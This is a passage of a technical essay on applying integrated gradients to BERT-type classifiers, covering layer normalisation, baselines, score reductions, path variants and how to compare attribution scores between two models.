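Hugging Face's *modeling bert*, a copy of the standard code, adds the word, position and segment embeddings, then applies layer normalisation to the sum before passing it to the first layer. MindNLP's implementation has the same components. A user can therefore compute scores for the word embeddings alone, for each of the three types of embedding separately, or for the combined vector after normalisation.

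When integrated gradients is applied only to the word embeddings, the position and segment embeddings stay fixed. The score for "lovely" at position 4 then reflects the effect of having that word there instead of a padding token.

Separate scores require a baseline for each type of embedding. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on question answering, uses padding tokens for the words, position 0 for every position and segment 0 for every segment. The position score of "lovely" then estimates an effect of word order, that of placing the word at position 4 instead of position 0. In a film review with only one segment, every segment score is zero because the segment is the same as in the baseline.

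The tutorial scores tokens for one model and one text. The model has to find the answer to "What is important to us?" in the sentence "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." For the end of the answer, "kinds" has both the highest word score (0.49) and the highest position score (0.85). For the start, "it" has the highest word score, and "power", the second piece of "empower", has the highest position score. The combined scores for the start differ from both, and the tutorial highlights "what" and "important" in the question.

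For the combined scores, the tutorial uses the same positions and segments in both runs, so only the words change. Scoring the word embeddings alone with the same padding baseline would give the same model outputs at both ends of the path as scoring the combined vector. By completeness, the two sets of scores would then have the same total. They could still divide that total differently, because layer normalisation turns a straight line between two word embeddings into a curve.

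A simpler function shows the effect. Suppose the first token has an embedding e₁, which the model squares before multiplying it by the second token's embedding e₂. Both embeddings move from 0 to 1, so the output e₁²e₂ also rises from 0 to 1:

| Where the path is straight | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before squaring | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| After squaring | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

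*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) defines IG for a hidden layer in a way that removes this discrepancy. The path stays straight at the input, and the hidden layer follows the resulting curve. In the example, the first token then still scores 2/3 after squaring. Captum's *Layer Attribution* lists a method of this kind as Layer Conductance, while Layer Integrated Gradients uses a new straight path at the chosen layer. In BERT's embedding block, the curved path would give each token the same total that it gets at the word embeddings, because layer normalisation treats each token separately. A description such as "IG at the embedding layer" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the exact point and path.

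One user of the BERT tutorial expected the separate scores to add up to the combined one. Lightrun's *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer*, a copy of the discussion, gives the user's combined score for "what" as 0.3861, but the separate scores as 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07, which add up to 0.08. A Captum developer pointed to the layer normalisation and dropout that follow the addition. Normalisation is the more likely cause, because dropout, which randomly sets numbers to zero during training, should be switched off for scoring.

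The tutorial's current code suggests two more reasons why the numbers would not have to add up, even without layer normalisation. Its separate calculation also moves the positions and segments, so the path starts from a different baseline. The code then rescales each set of scores by a different factor.

Scores in deeper layers no longer correspond to single words. After BERT's last layer, only the special token at the front affects the classification, so the other positions have gradients of zero and the front token receives the entire score. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) found that scores in later layers tended to concentrate on this token and therefore reported scores for the first layer. Scores from deeper layers can help locate information inside the network, but scores from the embedding block are better for comparing how two classifiers use the words "slow" and "lovely".

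### From hundreds of numbers to one

At BERT's embedding block, each token has 768 scores, one for each dimension. A reduction turns them into a single number. The usual choices for a vector s with d dimensions are

- the sum, s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d
- the mean, which is the sum divided by d
- the L1 norm, |s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s_d|
- the L2 norm, √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²), which is the vector's length.

With three dimensions and invented scores, the reductions give these results:

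| Token | Scores by dimension | Sum | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| slow | (2, −2, 1) | 1 | 0.33 | 5 | 3 |
| lovely | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| film | (−2, 2, −1) | −1 | −0.33 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.33 | 11 | 7 |

The sums add up to 1, which is how much the target rises from the baseline to the text if these scores are exact. The means add up to a third of that. Dividing by d doesn't change how tokens compare within one model, but it shrinks the scores of a model with 1,024 dimensions more than those of a model with 768.

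The norms lose the sign. "Slow" and "film" have the same L1 and L2 norms, although one raises the target and the other lowers it. The norms also lose completeness, since their totals of 11 and 7 don't correspond to any change in the output. Anyone who reports norms should therefore calculate the convergence delta from the original scores.

The sum has a different weakness, which is that positive and negative scores can cancel. "Slow" and "lovely" have the same sum, but the scores for "slow" include a 2 and a −2. Chen and colleagues note that a penalty on the sum is weak for training image classifiers to have stable attributions, because the individual attributions can change a great deal and still cancel. The same can happen between a reference model and an updated model. If the scores for "slow" went from (2, −2, 1) to (1, 0, 0) during fine-tuning, their sum would not change.

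It is debatable whether this cancellation hides anything important about the word. Editing the text can't change one dimension of "slow" and leave the others alone. The whole embedding moves from the baseline to the real word, and the sum is the part of the output change that IG assigns to that movement. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) includes the sum in its definition of IG, which is the dot product of the average gradient and the difference between the two embeddings.

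The norm also depends on the choice of axes for the embedding space, which has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose a token's embedding moves by (1, 1) and the average gradient is (1, −1). The scores by dimension are 1 and −1, with a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of about 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and adjust the network so that it still gives the same output for every text, the movement becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient (0, −1.41). Both scores are now 0, so the sum is unchanged but the norm has fallen to 0. This is a serious drawback when comparing models with separately learned embeddings, because there is no reason to expect their axes to match.

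The L2 norm of the gradient alone does not change under such a rotation. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses this norm to measure how much each input token contributes to a hidden vector, where the direction of the effect is not of interest. For a token's contribution for or against a decision, the paper treats the dot product as the natural choice.

The choice varies across software and research papers. Captum's tutorials and PyHealth use the sum. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for language models, uses the L2 norm, as does *Jacobian Scopes* in its test of IG on large language models. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) discusses an earlier gradient method that averages absolute values, and objects that the result contains no information about direction. *AD-KD* (2023), which uses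 IG to train a small model to imitate a larger one, interprets the size of a score as importance and its sign as the direction of the effect. A norm is never negative, so under this interpretation it can show importance but not direction.

Experiments are needed to determine which reduction best finds words that are known to matter. For score differences, the sum is the better default because it preserves the sign and the link to the output. When models have the same embeddings, it is also useful to report the L1 norm in a second column. A large norm with a sum near zero indicates that large positive and negative scores have cancelled.

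### Rescaling the scores of a sentence

After adding up the dimensions, Captum's BERT tutorial divides every token score by the L2 norm of all the token scores in the text:

rescaled scoreᵢ = scoreᵢ / √(score₁² + score₂² + … + scoreₙ²)

Dividing each token's score by the L2 norm of all the scores in the text puts them on a common scale, where their squares add up to 1. This differs from using the norm to combine one token's dimensions into a single score. The rescaling preserves signs, rankings and ratios within the text and makes the scores easy to display as colours, but it removes the overall size of the effect.

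Suppose a text has two tokens, with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 2 and 1 in another. Dividing each pair by its norm, about 0.224 for the first and 2.24 for the second, gives 0.89 and 0.45 in both models. The maps are identical, although the second model's output changed ten times as much.

Rescaling also makes every score depend on the other tokens. Two tokens with scores of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5, so their rescaled scores are 0.6 and 0.8. If a third token has a score of 12, the norm becomes 13:

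| Token | Raw score | Rescaled, two tokens | Rescaled, three tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 3 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Second | 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Third | 12 | – | 0.92 |

The first two tokens appear to have lost more than half their importance, but their raw scores have not changed. Rescaling can also reverse the direction of a change between two models. If fine-tuning moves the scores of two tokens from 3 and 4 to 4 and 12, the first token's raw score rises, but its rescaled score falls from 0.60 to 0.32.

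The effect also appears in the invented scores for classifiers A and B. The raw scores of "but" and "film" are both 0.1 lower in B. After rescaling, the difference is about −0.01 for "but" and −0.05 for "film". Anyone who wants to compare only the pattern of scores can rescale both maps and report the two norms beside them. Measuring a change in a word's contribution to the logit requires the raw scores.

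The "Attribution Score" column in Captum's display is also confusing. In the BERT tutorial, it contains 1.43 for the start of the answer and 2.00 for the end. These numbers are sums of rescaled scores, not the changes in the logits that completeness refers to. The delta stored with each map is still in the original units, so it cannot be compared with the rescaled scores.

If all of a text's scores are zero, their norm is also zero, and dividing by it gives an undefined value. This happens, for example, when a user asks for position scores but passes the same positions for the input and the baseline. The scores are then zero because the path did not vary the positions, so they do not show whether the model uses word order.

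### Word pieces and special tokens

The tokenizer in the BERT tutorial splits "empower" into "em" and "power", so Layer Integrated Gradients gives the word two scores. If these are 0.6 and −0.2, adding them gives 0.4, averaging gives 0.2 and taking the larger gives 0.6. Only addition preserves completeness, because it leaves the text's total score unchanged. Averaging would also lower the scores of rare words relative to common ones, because the tokenizer cuts rare words into more pieces. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), which uses Layer Conductance to study how a word's position affects its importance, adds up the scores of a word's pieces.

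Merging token scores into word scores is optional when two classifiers share a tokenizer, since their tokens already match. It is necessary when one tokenizer keeps "lovely" as a single token and another splits it into "love" and "ly", because the whole word is then the smallest unit both maps share. The separate token scores are still worth keeping, because a merged score of zero could come from two zeros or from 0.6 and −0.6.

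If the user also rescales the scores by dividing them by their L2 norm, the result depends on whether the pieces of a word are added before or after rescaling. Take a word with two pieces that score 3 and 4, followed by a word that scores 12. Rescaling first and then adding the pieces gives the first word 7/13, or 0.54. Adding first gives raw scores of 7 and 12, and the first word's rescaled score is 0.50. Adding first is more sensible, because the number of pieces then doesn't affect the scale.

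The baseline can also either keep or replace special tokens. The baseline in Captum's BERT tutorial keeps the token at the front and the separators between texts, and replaces everything else with padding. At the output of the embedding block, the special tokens have the same activation for the input and the baseline, so their scores are exactly zero. Padding in the input also gets a score of zero. For example, Captum's film-review tutorial adds four padding tokens to "Best film ever" to make seven tokens, and those four get no credit because the baseline consists of the same padding token.

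With other settings, special tokens do receive scores. When the tutorial scores positions separately, for instance, the separators move from position 0 in the baseline to their real positions, so they can receive part of the total score. With a baseline of zero vectors for the whole text, the front token also changes from its baseline value.

Many displays leave out special tokens, so the scores shown no longer add up to the change in the target. Suppose the logit rises by 2 in both classifiers, but special tokens account for 0.1 in A and 0.7 in B. The word scores add up to 1.9 in A and 1.3 in B, and a reader who sees only these might conclude that B makes less use of the review. Holding the special tokens fixed in both baselines prevents this. If that isn't possible, their scores should appear in a separate row.

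## How much do the scores depend on the baseline?

Besides deciding whether to keep the special tokens, anyone who applies IG to text must choose a vector to replace each ordinary word. This choice can change which word gets the highest score, even in a model simple enough to check by hand.

Take a model that reads two tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers. It multiplies the embedding at position 1 by the weights (2, 1) and the embedding at position 2 by (0, 3), then adds up the products. If the embeddings are (1, 1) and (0, 2), the output is 3 + 6 = 9. The slopes of this model are the same everywhere, so IG has no integration error, and each token's score is

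scoreᵢ = wᵢ · (eᵢ − b)

Here wᵢ stands for the weights at position i, eᵢ for the token's embedding and b for the baseline vector, which is the same at both positions.

| Baseline vector | Output at the baseline | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| (0, 2) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the zero baseline, token 2 scores twice as much as token 1. With the baseline (0, 2), token 2 scores zero because its embedding equals the baseline vector and so doesn't change along the path. The scores in both rows are exact and satisfy completeness, but those in the top row are relative to a pair of zero vectors, while those in the bottom row are relative to a text that contains the second token twice.

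Replacing one baseline b with another, b′, lowers each score by wᵢ · (b′ − b), which is 2 for token 1 and 6 for token 2. If both positions had the same weights, both scores would fall by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same, although a positive score could turn negative. In a transformer, the ranking can change because the slopes differ between tokens and also depend on the path from the baseline to the input.

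A token that matches the baseline scores zero, which also causes problems in practice. *LIG* (2026) applies IG inside transformer layers to measure how much each token contributes to each output position. One of its baselines is the output position's own token, so that token's contribution to itself is always zero. The method replaces this score with the token's score under a zero baseline, rescaled by the ratio of the other tokens' total scores under the two baselines.

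### What can stand for a missing word?

Sundararajan and colleagues justified using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For an image classifier, they used a black image to represent the absence of any object. Text has no equally obvious equivalent, and people have used at least five substitutes.

Sundararajan and colleagues preferred a vector of zeros as the baseline. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. They also acknowledged that a zero vector, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. Their text experiments used a convolutional network and a translation network built from LSTMs, an older recurrent design. The argument is weaker for BERT, which adds position and segment vectors to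 the word embedding and normalises the sum. Setting the word embedding to zero leaves the other two vectors, and normalisation then scales their sum up to the usual size.

A padding token is at least in the model's vocabulary, and it is meant to fill space without adding content. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that its embedding is untrained and so could lie close to some words and far from others. Even an all-zero padding embedding could be close to a word with a specific meaning, so the objection also applies to the zero baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also advise against padding, but for a conflicting reason: they suggest that pretraining or fine-tuning may have changed its embedding. Comparing the padding embedding in the reference model and the updated model would show whether fine-tuning changed it.

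Padding also causes a problem with the attention mask, a list that marks which positions a model should process. The mask normally excludes padding. But if a user passes Captum the mask for "a slow but lovely film", Captum uses the same mask in the baseline run, with every position marked as real. The model then processes a row of padding tokens as if they were words, which is unlike its training inputs.

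The unknown token replaces text that the tokenizer cannot represent, so it seems to fit the idea of a word without known content. However, a tokenizer that can split rare words into pieces seldom needs this token, so the model may have rarely seen it in training. The token may also indicate an unusual word rather than a missing one.

Mask tokens are much more common in BERT's pretraining, where they replace words that the model has to predict. Enguehard argues that the mask embedding is ideally as close to one word as to any other, and Sinha Roy and Kundu also consider it unbiased between words. But the masks in pretraining appear among real words, so a review made entirely of masks is still unusual input. When only one word is masked, the model can often predict it from the rest of the sentence, so masking removes only part of the information. Models without a mask token need a different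 baseline.

The remaining candidate is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. It favours no particular word, but a simple average gives a rare word piece as much weight as "the". The average also may not represent the absence of a word, just as the average of many photographs is not a black image.

### Should the output be near zero at the baseline?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output is close to zero at the baseline. The scores then add up to roughly the output itself, and a reader can interpret them without thinking about the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu use this rule to choose between mask and padding, and report these outputs for texts of different lengths:

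| Maximum sequence length | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output with mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output with padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The model's output on the mask baseline is close to zero for sequences of 25 tokens or more, but not for very short texts. Its output on the padding baseline is not close to zero in either case. A review as short as "a slow but lovely film" falls between the first two lengths in the table, so its scores could add up to noticeably less than the model's output for the review, even with a mask baseline.

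The rule makes the total easier to interpret, but meeting it is little evidence that the individual scores are good. Suppose a classifier has a positive logit of 0.8 at the padding baseline. If we subtract 0.8 from both of its logits for every input, the baseline output becomes zero. The class probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, and the IG scores stay the same because subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradients. The padding baseline now meets the rule, although the scores are no better than before.

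Whether a baseline's output should be near zero depends on the target. A difference of two logits is zero when the classifier is undecided, so a baseline with an output near zero is neutral. If the target is the probability of one of two classes, the undecided value is 0.5, and an output near zero means the classifier strongly favors the other class. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, because a near-zero output is not sufficient. Someone could alter an image of a microscope very slightly so that a network gives it a near-zero score for "elephant", but with that image as the baseline, the attribution scores would partly reflect the altered image.

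### Captum's default baseline

*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* warns that the quality of IG scores depends on the baseline and that users need to choose it carefully. But the software also runs if they don't choose one, in which case Captum's Layer Integrated Gradients uses a baseline with token ID 0 at every position.

Token 0 is padding in BERT, the beginning-of-text token in RoBERTa, and an exclamation mark in GPT-2. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists RoBERTa's padding token as number 1. In the forum thread *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, the user wangkuiyi added four zeros to the start of a GPT-2 prompt as padding, and the decoded text began with "!!!!".

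With default settings, the three models' scores for "lovely" would therefore measure its effect relative to padding, a beginning-of-text token and an exclamation mark. The default also replaces special tokens, so BERT's first token becomes padding and can receive a score. RoBERTa's first token is already number 0, so the replacement leaves it unchanged and it scores zero.

In Captum's ordinary Integrated Gradients, the same default means a vector of zeros if the user passes embeddings instead of token numbers. Two people could both report using the library's default baseline for BERT when one started from padding and the other from zeros. Passing the baseline explicitly and reporting its token or vector avoids this confusion.

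### What layer normalisation does to a zero baseline

Layer normalisation barely responds to a vector's size, so along a path from a vector of zeros, its output changes sharply near the baseline and almost stops changing afterwards. Suppose h is the vector that enters the normalisation for one token, with a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001. After a fraction α of the path, the vector is αh. At the first of 50 evenly spaced points, where α is 0.02, the normalised vector has already reached 99 percent of its final size.

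If stretching or shrinking h leaves the model's output F unchanged, the slope of F in the direction of h must be zero. By the chain rule, that slope is the token's gradient times input, summed over its dimensions:

Σⱼ hⱼ × ∂F/∂hⱼ ≈ 0

The same holds at every point αh beyond the very start of the path. A token's IG score is the average of these sums, so almost the entire path contributes nothing to it. Individual dimensions can still have large scores, but they cancel in the sum. By completeness, the whole change in output must come from the short part of the path next to the baseline.

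Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved a closely related result for gradient times input. They compared the total score of the numbers that enter a normalisation with the total score of the numbers that leave it:

total before = ε / (ε + variance) × total after

For the values above, this factor is about 1/100,000. Ali and colleagues call the effect a relevance collapse. *LibraGrad* derives the same limit for gradient times input.

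These proofs concern a single normalisation. Extending them to the token scores of a whole classifier is an inference, and it requires three conditions:

- The path has to reach zero at the vector that enters the normalisation. In BERT, this is the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings. If only the word embedding starts at zero, the other two keep the sum away from zero, and scaling the word embedding changes the sum's direction.
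- Every route from that vector to the output has to pass through the normalisation. BERT meets this condition because it normalises the combined embedding before the first layer. Other transformers normalise only inside each layer and also carry the original vector around the layer through a residual connection, which adds it to the layer's output. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that insensitivity to scale extends to a classifier's whole computation only without additions such as residual connections and bias terms.
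- The constant ε has to be small compared with the variance of the vector along most of the path.

When all three hold, a user can avoid the problem by starting the path after the normalisation. Layer normalisation turns a zero vector into its learned shift, so this shift is the matching baseline at the output of BERT's embedding block. If the tokens' vectors have equal variances, they grow at the same rate, and the new path gives exactly the scores that the original path would give with perfect integration. If the variances differ, the scores still add up to the same total, but they can be divided differently among the tokens.

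Ali and colleagues instead propose treating the denominator of the normalisation as a constant when computing gradients. *LibraGrad* does the same. This prevents the collapse, but the result is no longer the gradient of the model's function. Two networks with identical outputs could receive different scores if their designers wrote the normalisation differently, so implementation invariance would no longer be guaranteed.

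*LibraGrad* tested an image transformer by removing the highest-scoring parts of each image and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. IG averaged 36.6 over four datasets, compared with 37.0 for gradient times input and 26.9 for a random order, where higher is better. IG's 50 extra gradient calculations therefore brought no benefit. This result is consistent with the derivation but does not test it directly, because an image transformer adds position vectors and has residual connections.

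### Changing the path

Even with a sensible baseline, IG changes every word at once. Halfway along the path, all five words of "a slow but lovely film" are halfway to the baseline, and Enguehard points out that such a mixture may have a very different meaning from the original sentence.

Discretized IG, a 2021 method, tries to keep each intermediate vector meaningful by routing the path through the embeddings of real words. It requires every number in the embedding to move in only one direction between the baseline and the word. Few words satisfy this in all dimensions, so the method adjusts the numbers that don't, and the resulting points are only close to real word embeddings. Enguehard argues that the requirement is unnecessary because software can also approximate the integral along a path where the numbers change direction.

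Sinha Roy and Kundu object that these paths can go far from both endpoints. Their method, Uniform Discretized IG, marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, searches for real words near each point and picks one that fits the one-direction rule well. It then adjusts any of that word's numbers that still break the rule. The search makes it slower than both ordinary IG and Discretized IG.

Both methods satisfy completeness in theory, but their numerical errors are large. For BERT on SST2, a standard set of film-review sentences, Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median convergence delta of 44 percent for Discretized IG and 26 percent for their own method. On longer IMDB reviews, the medians are 110 and 15 percent. Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for 5 percent. Errors of this size could easily exceed a real difference between two models' scores.

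Sequential IG, which Enguehard introduced, changes one word at a time. To score "lovely", it masks that word, leaves the other four in place and integrates along the path from the masked word to the real one. It then repeats this for every other word. Completeness holds for each word separately:

scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

The right-hand side of this equation requires no gradients, so anyone who only wants the summed score for each word can skip the integration. They can instead run the model once on the full review and once with each word masked, which takes six runs for a five-word review. The integration path affects only how a word's score is divided among its embedding dimensions, so it does not change the sum.

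Sequential IG therefore has the same weakness as deleting single words. In the earlier function where either "lovely" or "superb" is enough for an output of 1, masking one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. In the function where both words are necessary, each scores 1, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1. Ordinary IG gives each word 1/2 in both cases. Sequential IG loses completeness because it scores each word on a separate change in output instead of dividing a single change among the words.

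Enguehard also says the method fails to preserve symmetry, but the example given does not show this. That example uses a symmetric model and two identical words. Masking either word gives the same output, so by the equation above the two scores are equal.

### How much of the improvement comes from the path?

Enguehard compared the three methods on three models and three sets of film reviews. One of the measures, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the prediction when the 20 percent of words with the highest scores are masked. Higher values are better:

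| Dataset and model | IG, mask | Discretized, mask | Sequential, mask | IG, padding | Discretized, padding | Sequential, padding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.564 | 0.186 | 0.297 | 0.585 |
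| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.441 | 0.186 | 0.404 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 0.291 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.331 | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.378 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.354 | 0.223 | 0.361 | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.318 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.360 |

Discretized IG does better than ordinary IG in all nine rows with a padding baseline and worse in all nine with a mask baseline, so testing only one baseline would lead to the wrong general conclusion about the path. Sequential IG beats ordinary IG in every row with padding and in seven of nine with masks. These results are less impressive than they look because Sequential IG scores a word by the effect of masking it, and the test also masks words.

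The baseline may also explain much of the advantage that Sinha Roy and Kundu found for Uniform Discretized IG. For BERT on SST2, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.293 for their method, which uses a mask baseline, and 0.237 for ordinary IG. Enguehard reports almost the same score for ordinary IG with a padding baseline, 0.235, but 0.345 with a mask baseline. The two experiments may differ in other details, but the comparison gives little reason to prefer the more complicated path that Uniform Discretized IG uses.

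If the user does run the integration, Sequential IG also multiplies the computation by the number of words, about 25 for an average SST2 sentence. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews took Enguehard around five days for BERT on one GPU. On SST2, Sequential IG with 10 steps per word needs about as much computation as ordinary IG with 250 steps, and it still had higher comprehensiveness, 0.373 compared with 0.352.

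In the same experiment, with 50 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the change in the model's output from a fully masked sentence by 0.304 for ordinary IG and 4.82 for Sequential IG. The gap for ordinary IG is a numerical error, so using more steps reduces it, to 0.055 with 250 steps. More steps would not close the gap for Sequential IG, because its scores are not designed to add up to that change.

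### Which baseline works best?

In the table above, masks do better than padding for ordinary IG in every row, including the three for RoBERTa. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion with another RoBERTa model, which measures agency, the extent to which a text is about pursuing and achieving goals.

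They tested zero, mask, padding and average-embedding baselines on tweets about COVID-19, sentences from IMDB reviews, stories about verbal abuse and very short tweets. The special tokens stayed the same in every baseline. They removed words with high scores to see how much the output changed, then kept only those words to see how well the model's original output was reproduced. The choice of baseline made little difference to the results of either test. The mask baseline was consistently the worst by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equally good.

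The two studies may disagree partly because they hid words differently. Enguehard masked the top-ranked words, which resembles the change that a mask baseline measures and so may favour that baseline. Aghababaei and colleagues removed words, which resembles none of their four baselines. The studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. Planting a cue that is known to decide the prediction gives a more direct test.

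Aghababaei and colleagues also measured the model's output at each baseline. Zero is a meaningful output because agency can be positive or negative. The output for masks hardly varied with text length but was always further from zero than the output for zero vectors. The outputs for padding and the average embedding were closest to zero for texts of roughly 10 to 20 tokens and much further away for long ones. The near-zero rule therefore favours zero vectors for this model, whereas Sinha Roy and Kundu chose masks by the same rule.

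The baselines ranked differently again on numerical accuracy. Masks, which did worst when words were removed, had the smallest integration error. Zero vectors were slightly worse, and padding and the average embedding were worst. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero vectors with 300 steps because zero was among the best on every measure. They also tried Sequential IG with a zero baseline. It took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for ordinary IG, and improved results on only one of the two word tests, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens.

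No baseline performs best in all of these experiments. For BERT-type classifiers, mask and zero-vector baselines are both defensible. The evidence against padding is strongest when the test itself masks words.

### Using several baselines

One response is to compute scores from several baselines and average them. The averaged scores still satisfy completeness, except that they add up to the output for the text minus the average output at the baselines. In the two-token model, averaging the scores from (0, 0) and (0, 2) gives 2 for token 1 and 3 for token 2. The outputs at these baselines are 0 and 8, which average 4, so the scores add up to 5, the text's output of 9 minus 4.

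Averaging the scores from several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. The two agree in a linear model, where the baseline (0, 1) also gives scores of 2 and 3. But if the output is x² and the input is 2, the baselines −1 and 1 each give a score of 3, while their average, 0, gives 4. A user who replaces many baselines with one average vector is therefore using a different method.

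Captum offers GradientShap, a faster relative of IG that samples at random from a set of baselines. Its documentation recommends supplying more than one baseline, and by default the method draws only five random samples per text. GradientShap did worse than ordinary IG in tests by Enguehard and by Aghababaei and colleagues, though Aghababaei and colleagues found that it took about a tenth of the time. The rough sampling may explain some of the gap, so these results don't rule out averaging full IG scores over several baselines.

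Averaging scores across baselines can also hide how much they depend on the baseline. In the two-token model, the averaged scores of 2 and 3 do not show that the ranking reversed between baselines. Reporting the scores from each baseline separately is more informative. If "slow" has the highest score in classifier B with masks, zeros and padding, its top rank does not depend on which of these the user picked. If it has the highest score only with padding, the result should be reported as an effect relative to padding. Classifier A needs the same check, because a baseline that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for the other.

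## When can the scores of one model be subtracted from those of another?

The difference of −1.3 between the two classifiers' scores for "lovely" in the film-review table has a definite meaning only if the scores were calculated in similar enough ways.

### The difference is itself an IG score

Suppose A and B have the same embeddings, and we score both with the same baseline, the same straight path and the same kind of target. Write F_A and F_B for the two targets as functions of the embeddings x, and D for the difference between them:

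D(x) = F_B(x) − F_A(x)

For any input number i, both scores contain the same factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and both average slopes over the same points. At each point, the slope of D is B's slope minus A's. Therefore

IGᵢ(B) − IGᵢ(A) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F_B/∂xᵢ − ∂F_A/∂xᵢ] dα = IGᵢ(D)

This is the linearity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues with weights of 1 and −1. D is a real function, which a programmer could build by feeding the same embeddings to both models and subtracting the outputs. Completeness applies to it as to any other function:

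Σᵢ [IGᵢ(B) − IGᵢ(A)] = [F_B(x) − F_A(x)] − [F_B(x′) − F_A(x′)]

The score differences add up to the gap between the two models' outputs for the review minus the gap at the baseline. In the film-review table, they add up to 0.2. The total would be the same whether B's target output is 0.2 higher than A's for the review and equal to it at the baseline, or 1.2 higher for the review and 1.0 higher at the baseline.

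The derivation does not depend on the layers above the embeddings, so B could have six layers and A twelve. It also holds for the approximate scores that software computes, if both runs use the same integration steps. The convergence delta of the difference is then B's delta minus A's. For example, if B's delta is 0.05, the total is off by 0.01 when A's delta is 0.04 and by 0.09 when A's delta is −0.04.

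The identity holds when a token's scores are summed across dimensions, but it can fail when their norm is taken instead. For example, if a token's scores by dimension are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, both have an L2 norm of 1, so the norms differ by zero, but D's scores are (−1, 1), which have a norm of √2.

### When only the baseline output moves

Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "lovely" and x₂ be 1 if it contains "superb"; each is 0 otherwise. The reference model's target is 2x₁ + x₂. Fine-tuning adds the term (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which is 1 if both words are missing and 0 otherwise.

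| Words in the review | Reference model | Updated model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only "lovely" | 2 | 2 |
| Only "superb" | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the added term has a slope of −(1 − α) with respect to each input, which averages −1/2. So the score for "lovely" falls from 2 to 1.5, and the score for "superb" falls from 1 to 0.5. The prediction for the review and the effect of deleting either word stay the same. The two score differences add up to −1, which is the added term's value at the review (0) minus its value at the baseline (1).

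Whether that is a mistake depends on what the baseline represents. If (0, 0) is a review that contains neither word, the updated model really does rate such reviews more favourably. But if it is a row of mask tokens, the scores have shifted because of an input that no user will submit.

The prediction can also change when the scores don't. If fine-tuning adds 0.5 to the target for every input, every score difference is zero. A change in the model between the two ends of the path can also redistribute the scores without changing the output at either end. For example, adding x₁(1 − x₂) to the reference model doesn't change the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it raises the score of "lovely" by 0.5 and lowers that of "superb" by 0.5. These score differences reflect a real change in the model, since a review with only "lovely" now gets 3 instead of 2.

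Anyone who reports score differences should therefore also report each model's output at the text and at the baseline. Picking a baseline with an output near zero is more useful here than with a single model, where it is weak evidence of good scores. If both models' baseline outputs are near zero, the baseline term nearly vanishes and the score differences add up to the change in the prediction.

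In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) leave this term out. They subtract the scores of two model versions, using the same baseline and class for both, and check whether the differences add up to the change in output at the input. Their scores come from replacing one feature at a time, so they don't expect an exact match. But even exact IG scores would fail this check whenever the two versions' baseline outputs differed. In the example above, the differences add up to −1, while the output change is 0.

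### When fine-tuning has changed the embeddings

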